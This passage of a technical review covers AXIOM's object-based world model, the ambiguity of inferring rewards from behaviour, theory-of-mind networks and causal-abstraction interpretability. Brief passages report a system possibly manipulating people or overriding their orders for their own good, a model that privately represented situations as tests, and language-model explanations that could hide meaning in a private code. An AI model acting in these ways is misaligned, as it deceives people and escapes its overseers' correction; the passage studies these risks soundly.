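AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM needed another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step for planning, which BBF does not do. Heins and colleagues report about 30 minutes per game for both AXIOM and BBF, and 2.5 hours for DreamerV3. Their step times suggest AXIOM would need about an hour and a half with all 512 simulated sequences, though they found 64 or 128 sequences worked nearly as well.

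### Which parts helped

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions and the agent would otherwise have to learn about each place separately. Setting the interaction distance by hand raised the score in nine games, but the researchers had to tune it for each game.

The information-gain bonus lowered the total reward in eight of the ten games. Collisions are informative early on, so the bonus encourages the agent to have more of them. In Cross, the player has to get across a busy road. The version without the bonus got the best score in the table, −7, because it hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross. A high score in this game does not mean an agent has learned to play it.

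None of these versions removes the objects, and AXIOM differs from the two networks in more than its slots. It also learns and plans differently, and it saw the full frames while the networks received shrunken ones. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of its lead came from having objects built in. A version with the same learning rule and planner but unstructured latent variables would have tested this better.

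### Changing colours and shapes

Halfway through training, the researchers changed either the shapes of the objects, from squares to circles and triangles, or all the colours. New shapes had little effect on AXIOM, because the identity model still matched the objects to their old types. New colours often reduced its reward for a while, because AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behave. In Explode, where the player catches bombs, AXIOM gave the bomber the player's previous type when the bomber turned yellow.

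The researchers then made the identity model ignore colour, which they could do because they knew which numbers represented it. In Explode, the model went back to assigning the objects their old types, and the drop in reward disappeared. This did not help in Hunt and Fruits, because rewards and hazards have the same shape in those games.

The networks also coped with the changes. New shapes did not affect DreamerV3's performance, which sometimes dipped and recovered after a colour change, much like AXIOM's. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, perhaps because it had not yet learned much that could be disrupted.

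### What a person can read

A person can read an object's position, colour, size and velocity directly from its slot, and each motion law is a short list of coefficients. Contexts are also easy to plot. For Impact, Heins and colleagues drew them as patches on the screen, coloured by expected reward. A patch of expected penalty lay along the bottom edge, where the player misses the ball.

The plot agrees with the rules of the game, but it is one example that the researchers chose. The colour test is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how AXIOM used particular numbers and got the result expected from the meanings assigned to those numbers. They did not report how closely the slots matched the objects' true positions and velocities, although they wrote the games and could have recorded the true values.

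Such a comparison would be useful because labelled numbers can be inaccurate. Suppose a square 10 pixels wide slides behind a wall that hides its right half. A cluster fitted to the visible pixels has its centre 2.5 pixels too far left and only half the true width. A two-coloured object could take up two slots. In Fruits, the player catches fruit in an invisible basket, which cannot have a slot because it has no pixels. AXIOM can learn only that fruit in a certain area near the player brings a reward.

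AXIOM's learned parts have no assigned meanings beyond their general form. For example, if air resistance grows with the square of speed, AXIOM needs several linear laws to approximate it, and none of them is the true law. The number of linear laws it creates depends on the threshold.

Contexts also record what occurs together, whether or not one thing causes the other. Suppose a hidden timer turns a lamp red and at the same moment stops a ball beside it. AXIOM could store a readable context in which a ball near a red lamp stops. It would then wrongly predict that painting the lamp red stops the ball.

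### Programs with soft constraints

Theory-based reinforcement learning also builds in knowledge about objects, but it fixes less of the model's form in advance. The agent's hypotheses are small programs that describe how a game works, such as "when the ball touches a brick, the brick disappears". According to Da Costa and colleagues, agents that maintain probabilities over such programs can learn as efficiently as people. These are the program-searching game players from the argument about core knowledge, and they learned in a more human-like way when they had that knowledge.

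In these systems, core knowledge acts as a soft constraint, making some programs improbable at the start without excluding them. Suppose the agent begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a program in which two objects affect each other at a distance. If each of several independent observations is ten times as probable under that program as under its rival, three observations make the odds even and a fourth makes them 10 to 1 in favour. Such an agent could learn that magnets act at a distance. AXIOM's limit on interaction distance is a hard constraint, which no number of observations can overturn.

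This flexibility requires a larger search, since there are far more programs than ways to fill in AXIOM's clusters. Even a program that predicts a game well may not be the one the game's designers wrote.

### Whether built-in structure costs too much

AXIOM and the program-based agents work in games with a few clearly separate objects. Critics doubt that readable models can compete with general ones in more complicated worlds. This disagreement also arises in an exchange on the forum LessWrong about a more ambitious proposal. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a series of posts from September 2025, Ruthenis proposes compressing large amounts of data into a world model that people could read like a large computer program.

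Ruthenis accepts that symbolic methods have a poor record. The opening post, *Research Agenda*, attributes this to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures, and argues that efforts to make the search easier lead back to something like a neural network. It concludes that the learning process should be free to take any form, as long as its output is symbolic. AXIOM's model, by contrast, is structured at every stage of learning. AXIOM avoids most of the search only because its designers fixed the form of the model in advance.

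One commenter objected that people don't understand how many of their own skills work, such as a native speaker's grasp of grammar or a scientist's sense of which problems are promising. The commenter guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable world model from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6. Another argued that methods that need much human work will fall behind those that need only more computing power, because computing power grows exponentially and the supply of researchers does not.

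Ruthenis replied that everything except the final reading would be automatic, and that the extra length needed for readability would stay constant as models grew, because an interpreter of fixed length can translate any programming language into any other. But such a translation does not make the result readable, since a neural network written out in Python is also a program. The post argues that a network has to list every parameter, so a shorter and clearer description should exist if the world divides neatly into parts. That condition is the point in dispute, and Ruthenis leaves open how the compression would work. In any case, the reply does not defend AXIOM, because people designed its assumptions by hand. Heins and colleagues name this as its main limitation and hope that later versions will infer such assumptions from data, so that the method can be applied to Atari games or Minecraft.

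Defenders of built-in structure can answer that AXIOM matched BBF on Hunt with about a tenth of the data, and BBF did not catch up on Gold even with ten times the data. This matters when data are expensive to collect, for example because collecting them wears out or breaks a robot. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM as evidence that their approach is practical, but this is not an independent assessment because Da Costa works at VERSES, the company where Heins and others developed AXIOM.

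AXIOM's advantage might not last against a general agent with a pretrained image encoder. BBF and DreamerV3 started each game with no knowledge of objects, but such an encoder would have learned something about them from other images. To find out whether AXIOM's built-in objects still save data, researchers would have to compare it with an agent of this kind, preferably in games that neither team designed.

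## Models of other agents: what behaviour reveals about goals

AXIOM would treat a second player in one of its games like any other object, and learn in which contexts that player tends to move left or right. This works only in familiar contexts. Suppose Ana walks to the same café every morning. A model that has learned only her route cannot predict what she will do when the café closes. An agent model explains the walk by what she wants (coffee), what she believes (that the café is open) and how she uses both to choose a route. If she learns that the café has closed, the model changes that one belief and predicts that she will go to another café.

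A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function R gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains everything about how the person decides, including biases and, in this simple version, false beliefs. An observer sees only π, and inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer R from it.

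### One habit, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing the planner. They assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, so collecting more data would not help. Suppose that Ana always chooses coffee over tea. At least three explanations fit:

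| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How Ana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for any policy if the reward is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for all others. The three explanations predict the same behaviour, but they imply different ways to help. Under the first, the helper should bring Ana coffee, under the second tea, and under the third the choice makes no difference. All three may also be wrong, and perhaps Ana cares most about sleeping well but underestimates how long coffee keeps her awake.

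Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an agent trying to help could do as a result. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward that fits the behaviour and under which the helper falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible loss.

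Watching Ana in more situations does not remove the problem. In every new situation, the anti-rational explanation reverses both the reward and the way of choosing, so the two reversals cancel.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

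- Any explanation (p, R) yields the policy by running p on R, which takes little extra code. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
- The three explanations in the table can each be built from the policy with little extra code. So the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus a small constant.

These steps put all three within a small constant of the simplest explanation. Simplicity also cannot distinguish Ana's true reward from its negative. Adding two minus signs to a program for the true pair (p, R) gives a program for (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward as p treats its negative. The two programs have almost the same length and produce the same behaviour.

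The constants are small only in programming languages that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language with a single symbol for the intended explanation, but choosing that language would require already knowing that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended explanation is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The claim that the intended explanation is more complex is a conjecture, but the argument about opposite rewards does not depend on it.

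They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or which rewards are likely. People make such assumptions all the time, for example when they assume that someone who lost a chess game was trying to win. Restricting the planner serves the same purpose here as restricting the decoder did for images.

### What remains when the planner is known

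Most methods for inverse reinforcement learning assume a particular planner, usually one that picks the best action or picks better actions more often. This rules out the anti-rational explanation but leaves other ambiguities. For example, all behaviour is trivially optimal if every action has the same reward, as Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

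Another ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Ana walks from home through a park to the café, where the walk ends. Her true reward is 1 for reaching the café and 0 for everything else. Let Φ be 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere.

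| | True reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Park to café | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Discounted total | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |

The totals agree for every route because the added terms cancel along the way and leave only −Φ at the starting point, which does not depend on the route. But anyone who read R′ as a description of Ana's goals would conclude that she loves entering the park and hates going to the café.

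Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for one kind of planner. Their agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value, including later rewards, and λ sets how random the choices are. The frequencies of its choices therefore reveal differences in total value. If λ is 1 and Ana picks one action three times as often as another, the first action's total value is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

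They prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward gives the observed policy and makes v(s) the total value of being in state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow. One number per state therefore remains free. With ten states and three actions there are 30 rewards to find, but only 20 independent probabilities to observe, which leaves 10 free numbers.

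### Two people with different patience

The ambiguity persists because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that observing a second agent with the same reward can separate the two, if that agent has a different discount factor or lives in a sufficiently different environment.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each be at home or in the park, and at every step can stay or go to the other place. They have the same reward, but Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. Now suppose that a wrong reward fits both of them. Its error must have the form 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to fit Ana, and 0.5Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) to fit Ben, so these must be equal for every move:

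- staying at home: −0.1Φ(home) = −0.5Ψ(home)
- staying in the park: −0.1Φ(park) = −0.5Ψ(park)
- going from home to the park: 0.9Φ(park) − Φ(home) = 0.5Ψ(park) − Ψ(home).

The first two equations give Ψ = 0.2Φ in both places. Substituting this into the third gives 0.8Φ(park) = 0.8Φ(home). So Φ is the same in both places, and the error adds the same constant to the reward of every move. This constant does not affect any decision, so nobody could detect it from behaviour.

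The method fails if people's choices do not affect where they go next. If a bus carried Ana and Ben back and forth whatever they did, we could never infer from their choices how much they liked the park. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. This example has two states, so the required rank is 3.

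As with recovery through varied interventions, the information comes from differences in the data, and those differences need to be large. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the last step would be 0.09Φ(park) = 0.09Φ(home), so errors in the estimated probabilities would matter about nine times as much. The observer must also know λ, both discount factors and how actions change the state, and must be right that the two people share a reward. If λ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

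Amin and Singh found that if an agent always chooses optimally, observing it in a few environments chosen by the experimenter is enough to recover its reward, except for the scale and an added constant. None of these results resolves the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, because their reversed planner fits behaviour in any number of environments.

### Which ambiguities matter

Ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to compare sources of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

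| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the best actions in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisy choices of actions | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
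| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | Also the scale, and sometimes more | Not always |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If someone picks the worse of two walks 45% of the time, the walks must be nearly equal in value, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which walk is better. This advantage holds only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

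The second row includes an ambiguity that is harmless in one environment but serious in another. Suppose Ana takes a bus that is punctual half the time. We can infer from her behaviour that the ride is worth 5 to her on average. It might be worth 10 when the bus is punctual and 0 when it is late, or 5 either way. If a new timetable makes the bus punctual 90% of the time, the ride is worth an average of 9 under the first reward and 5 under the second. A reward of −126.25 for a punctual bus and 136.25 for a late one also averages 5 under the old timetable, but it averages −100 under the new one.

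Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the effects of actions differ between two environments, rewards that fit the behaviour in the first can give those actions any expected value in the second. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on an action's outcome. Cao and colleagues instead assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which removes this ambiguity. That assumption would be false in the bus example, because the average reward for boarding changes with the timetable.

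A false account of Ana's motives may do no harm if the aim is to predict or imitate her, but it can if the aim is to help her. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses this difference and adds that the assumed planner is always somewhat wrong for people. For example, standard methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people favour immediate rewards more than a constant rate implies. Ana may decide in the evening to skip cake the next day and then buy some when she passes the bakery. A model with a constant rate must treat one of these decisions as an error or as a change in what she wants. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which unrealistic planners led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more realistic ones reduced them. They do not expect anyone to remove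 such errors completely, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

### An early network with separate modules

A neural network might learn from examples how agents plan, so that nobody has to write a planner by hand. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presents such a network, ToMnet, named after the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Its character network summarises an agent's past episodes, and its mental-state network summarises the current episode so far. A prediction network uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

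The agents moved around small grids with walls and four coloured objects, and each agent preferred one object. To test for false beliefs, the researchers adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child watches someone leave a room, sees an object moved while they are away, and must say where the person will look for it. In the grid version, the agent saw its preferred object and then had to visit another square before returning. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet could see the whole grid.

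The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position when a swap happened in view, but its behaviour did not change when the swap happened out of view. ToMnet predicted this pattern for agents it had not seen in training, and even when its training data contained no swaps. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents can see, and predicted that distant swaps would affect them somewhat.

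This is good evidence that ToMnet predicts what agents do when they are mistaken. It is weaker evidence that ToMnet represents beliefs, because a rule such as "distant changes have little effect on the next move" would give much the same predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that the result is not due to anything special about the architecture.

Predictions were best with both the character and mental-state networks. The design separates past episodes from the current one, but it does not ensure that goals are separated from beliefs. In a simple task, the researchers could read agents' preferred objects from a character summary of two numbers. A harder task needed eight numbers, and they could find no clear structure in them. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in the summary, two numbers reflected the type of agent, two reflected its preferred object, and the other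 four carried no information. The summaries also separated agents that followed walls on the left from agents that followed walls on the right, a distinction the researchers had not known about. The evidence that agent type and preferred object were separated is a set of plots, and no theorem explains when to expect this separation.

Rabinowitz and colleagues had to supply labels to get explicit beliefs. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. The reports did not influence the agents' actions, so even predicting them perfectly would not show which beliefs caused the behaviour. A case study of a later version, ToMnet-N, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concluded that its performance came mainly from recognising patterns, not from inferring mental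 states.

### Beliefs and desires with labels

Recent systems still face this problem. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) arranges latent variables in three levels inspired by beliefs, desires and intentions. The hierarchy improved predictions of movement on a campus map with 3,185 locations, but the researchers found that nothing tied the latent variables to actual mental states.

Much the same team then used labels in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, such as cafés, in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places they believe to be open. Every place is actually open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

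The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten past walks, and their beliefs from those walks plus five recent ones. If someone who usually visits a café has stopped going, the network can infer that they think it has closed. The final part of the network predicts the pedestrian's destination from these estimates and a summary of the current walk, with no other access to the past walks. During training, the simulator supplies the correct desires, beliefs and destinations.

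The labels matter because different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian's preferences among four cafés are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and they believe that the first has closed. They will then choose the other three 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. A pedestrian who thinks every café is open, but whose preferences are 0%, 60%, 20% and 20%, will behave identically. Older walks help to tell the two apart only because the simulator keeps preferences fixed, whereas a real person who stops visiting a café may have tired of it.

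The network predicted destinations better than networks trained without belief and desire labels. It did about as well as a network with the same labels whose final part could use the summaries of past walks directly, so the improvement seems to come from the labels. The restricted design adds a way to edit beliefs and desires separately. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's desires with a preference for another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to suitable places. Marking a place as closed lowered its predicted probability, but the effect was less straightforward, possibly because the summary of the current walk still contains clues about the person's destination that editing the belief does not remove. The researchers explicitly do not claim that beliefs and desires are identifiable without labels.

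Planning systems have made little use of agent models. *MetaMind* (2026) presents a world model for settings with several agents and reports no known earlier world model that used explicit inference about other minds for planning. A proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would combine a learned model of the environment with an explicit model of partners, so that an agent could simulate their responses before acting.

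There is much less evidence for agent modules than for object slots. Slot models have theorems on when each slot must hold one object, experiments that measure recovery without labels, and comparisons with other models on photographs. For agents, the theorems about rewards assume a known planner and do not cover modules like those in ToMnet. Experiments with such modules mostly use small simulated worlds, and the clearest separation of beliefs from desires relies on labels that nobody has for real people.

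### Aligning systems by inferring preferences

Da Costa and colleagues want AI systems to infer people's world models and preferences, and then act on those preferences. They work within active inference, a theory that describes an agent as acting to make its observations probable under its own model of the world. Because this model describes how the agent wants things to go, learning it would reveal the agent's preferences. Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's well-being as log P(d), where P(d) is the probability that its model gives to the data d it receives. A helpful system would act to keep this value high for the people around it.

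The system has to infer the model P from people's behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues suggest assuming that people minimise some objective, such as expected free energy, the quantity that guides action in active inference. The designer's chosen objective is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a wrong choice can lead the system to infer the wrong preferences.

The system must also separate what people want from what they expect. Suppose Ana leaves home early because her train is usually late. If the inferred model gives late trains a high probability because they are common, the formula counts another late train as good for her. The definition works as intended only if P reflects her preferences, but leaving early is also evidence of her expectations. Core knowledge about agents may help a system recognise that Ana has preferences, but it does not determine what they are.

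Da Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of assuming that the other agent has the same model as oneself. This supplies a planner at once, but they acknowledge that it does not suit agents that are built differently, such as an AI system and a person. They also expect such systems to ask questions when they are uncertain. Asking questions can distinguish between many explanations that observing actions cannot, but the system still needs a model of how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

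The proposal remains conceptual, since agents that can represent others with different world models do not yet exist. Da Costa and colleagues warn that understanding people does not make a system benevolent, because it could use the same knowledge to manipulate them. They also note that alignment does not always require an explicit model of others. Gut bacteria, for example, generally serve their host's interests without modelling the host's mind.

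They also note that such a system might override people's orders for their own good, so they recommend limiting its power to intervene until it understands people's interests better than they do. Checking whether a system had reached that point would require knowing people's interests without relying on the system's own assumptions about how people choose.

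## Assigning known variables to chosen parts of a network

In Doering's simulation of pedestrians, labels determined which numbers in the network stood for beliefs and which for desires. For most networks, researchers instead search for meaningful variables after training, and they may find several incompatible sets that pass the same tests.

### Searching a trained network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains one common test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons holds the sum S = x + y, to which later layers add z. The researcher runs the network on a source input, 4, 5 and 6, and records these neurons' values. The researcher then runs it on a base input, 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites the neurons with the recorded values. If the guess is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An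 output of 6 would suggest that the neurons have no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that they supply all three numbers.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the suspected algorithm's prediction. The test is stricter than checking whether a second network can read S from the neurons, because neurons can carry information that the rest of the network never uses.

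Even with perfect interchange accuracy, many explanations of a network may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. They tested two algorithms for computing XOR. One computes "at least one" and "not both" and joins them with AND, while the other computes "only A" and "only B" and joins them with OR.

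| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms discard different information. Only the second algorithm's intermediate values show which input was 1. Yet both fitted the same trained network. The researchers found 159 ways to assign the intermediate steps to neurons, all with 100% interchange accuracy.

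They also worked in the other direction. They deleted parts of the network to find every remaining piece, or circuit, that still computed XOR on its own, and then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates. The 85 circuits they found had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the swap method. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after four gates. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

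These are toy networks, and the result might not carry over to large ones. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They give one larger example, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### A map that does the network's work

In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to a layer's values, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse map before the network continues. They usually train a linear map to make the swaps succeed. But the definition of the test also allows nonlinear maps, and some variables seem to have nonlinear codes.

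Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs give different values in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
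- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to every step of the algorithm.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose a hidden layer preserves x, y and z but never computes x + y. An arbitrary map can identify the source input from the layer's values, look up 4 + 5 = 9, and put 9 in the coordinate reserved for S, so the map does the addition rather than the layer. After the swap, the inverse map receives S = 9 and the remaining coordinates of the base input, which encode z = 3. The swap succeeds because the inverse map only has to return values that make the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that such values exist.

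Allowing any invertible function can make a network appear to contain almost any variable, even when the network computes something else. The two decoders for one set of images relied on the same freedom.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which should end with "Ana". The suspected algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet a nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfectly accurate even for untrained models with random weights.

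In a separate experiment, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. This suggests that the skill came from facts the map had learned about particular names, not from information supplied by the language model. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this.

Linear maps did not reach perfect accuracy on untrained models, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task. This makes them more informative if the network encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow when it is unclear whether the network does so.

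Other methods also find patterns in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares these results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

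### Interpretation after training in late 2026

Some of the largest interpretability teams have given up full explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and others, December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now puts more weight on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. This is urgent partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from their text.

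*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe the internal values of the model being studied in words, and another to reconstruct the values from the description. The method helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a private code in which "rain" meant "French" could work just as well. Both models start as copies of the one being studied, which probably helps words keep their usual meanings, and the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

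Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, that most individual neurons are already readable, even in very large models. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. Cammarata reports that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Designers made these improvements to help deep networks learn, so the readability was a side effect.

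If Cammarata is right, researchers could often work with the neurons directly, without a map. That would remove the freedom Sutter's team exploited, but it would not by itself show which algorithm the neurons carry out together, because the XOR networks also had many explanations at the level of single neurons.

### Training a network to pass the swap test

Instead of searching for the neurons that hold a variable, a designer can choose them in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn the swap test into a training objective, which they call interchange intervention training. For the sum of three numbers, it would work as follows:

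1. The designer writes down a causal model, S = x + y and output = S + z. This is a structural causal model like the one for the lamp, but without noise.
2. The designer chooses which neurons will hold S, such as half of one hidden layer.
3. The training program draws a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, it sets S to the source's value, 9, and keeps z = 3. The model's output, 12, becomes the target.
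4. The program runs the network on the source, copies the values of the chosen neurons into the run on the base, and lets the later layers compute an output.
5. If the output is 14, say, the program adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 12. The earlier layers receive two corrections, one through each run.

The program repeats steps 3 to 5 with many pairs of inputs. When the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so training on that pair is ordinary training on the task.

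If the loss reaches zero for every pair, the chosen neurons must affect the output exactly as S does in the causal model. For example, copying them from (4, 5, 6) must have the same effect as copying them from (2, 7, 0), since S is 9 in both cases. The network may still encode S in any form its later layers can use, such as 2S.

A network can be perfect at its task and still fail the swap test. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons that computes AND for inputs a and b, each 0 or 1:

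h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b.

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only the input (1, 1) passes this threshold, with a sum of 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. But the designer wants h₁ to stand for a and h₂ for b. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The causal model outputs "true", because a and b are now both 1. The network relied on the traces of b in h₁ and of a in h₂ to bring the sum above 1. For each neuron, 3 of the 16 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

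One step of interchange training fixes all of them. It raises the weights 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold to about 0.95, and leaves the two weights of 0.05 unchanged. So h₁ still carries a trace of b, but it no longer changes any answer. Passing the swap test establishes how the network uses a neuron, but the neuron may still contain other information that a component added later could pick up, as with object slots.

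### What interchange training achieved

The first benchmark uses images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the correct answer. Certain digits never appear in certain positions in the training images. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3. The test images contain the missing cases.

Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of a standard image network, ResNet18, into quarters and assigned one digit to each. They compared interchange training with two other ways to use the same knowledge. One trains the network to predict each digit from its assigned quarter, and the other makes new training images by swapping digits between existing ones. The table gives percentages.

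| Training | Correct answers: training images | Correct answers: test images | Interchange accuracy: test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Predicting the digits | 99.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| New images | 99.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange | 99.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Interchange and predicting the digits | 99.6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Interchange within the same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 16.9 |

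Most of the improvement in the last row seems to come from new combinations, whether the program creates them in the network or in the images. In the full method, the program can copy the values for a 1 from the bottom left to the top right, which gives the network practice with a case missing from the training images. When the program swapped values only between matching positions, the network failed the test, even though its interchange accuracy on the training images was 99.5%. Swapping digits in the images themselves worked almost as well as the full method.

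The second benchmark, ReaSCAN, requires a network to turn a command into a series of moves on a grid. The network's designers assigned parts of two layers to the target's size, colour and shape and to its horizontal and vertical distance. The table shows the percentage of commands for which the network produced exactly the right moves.

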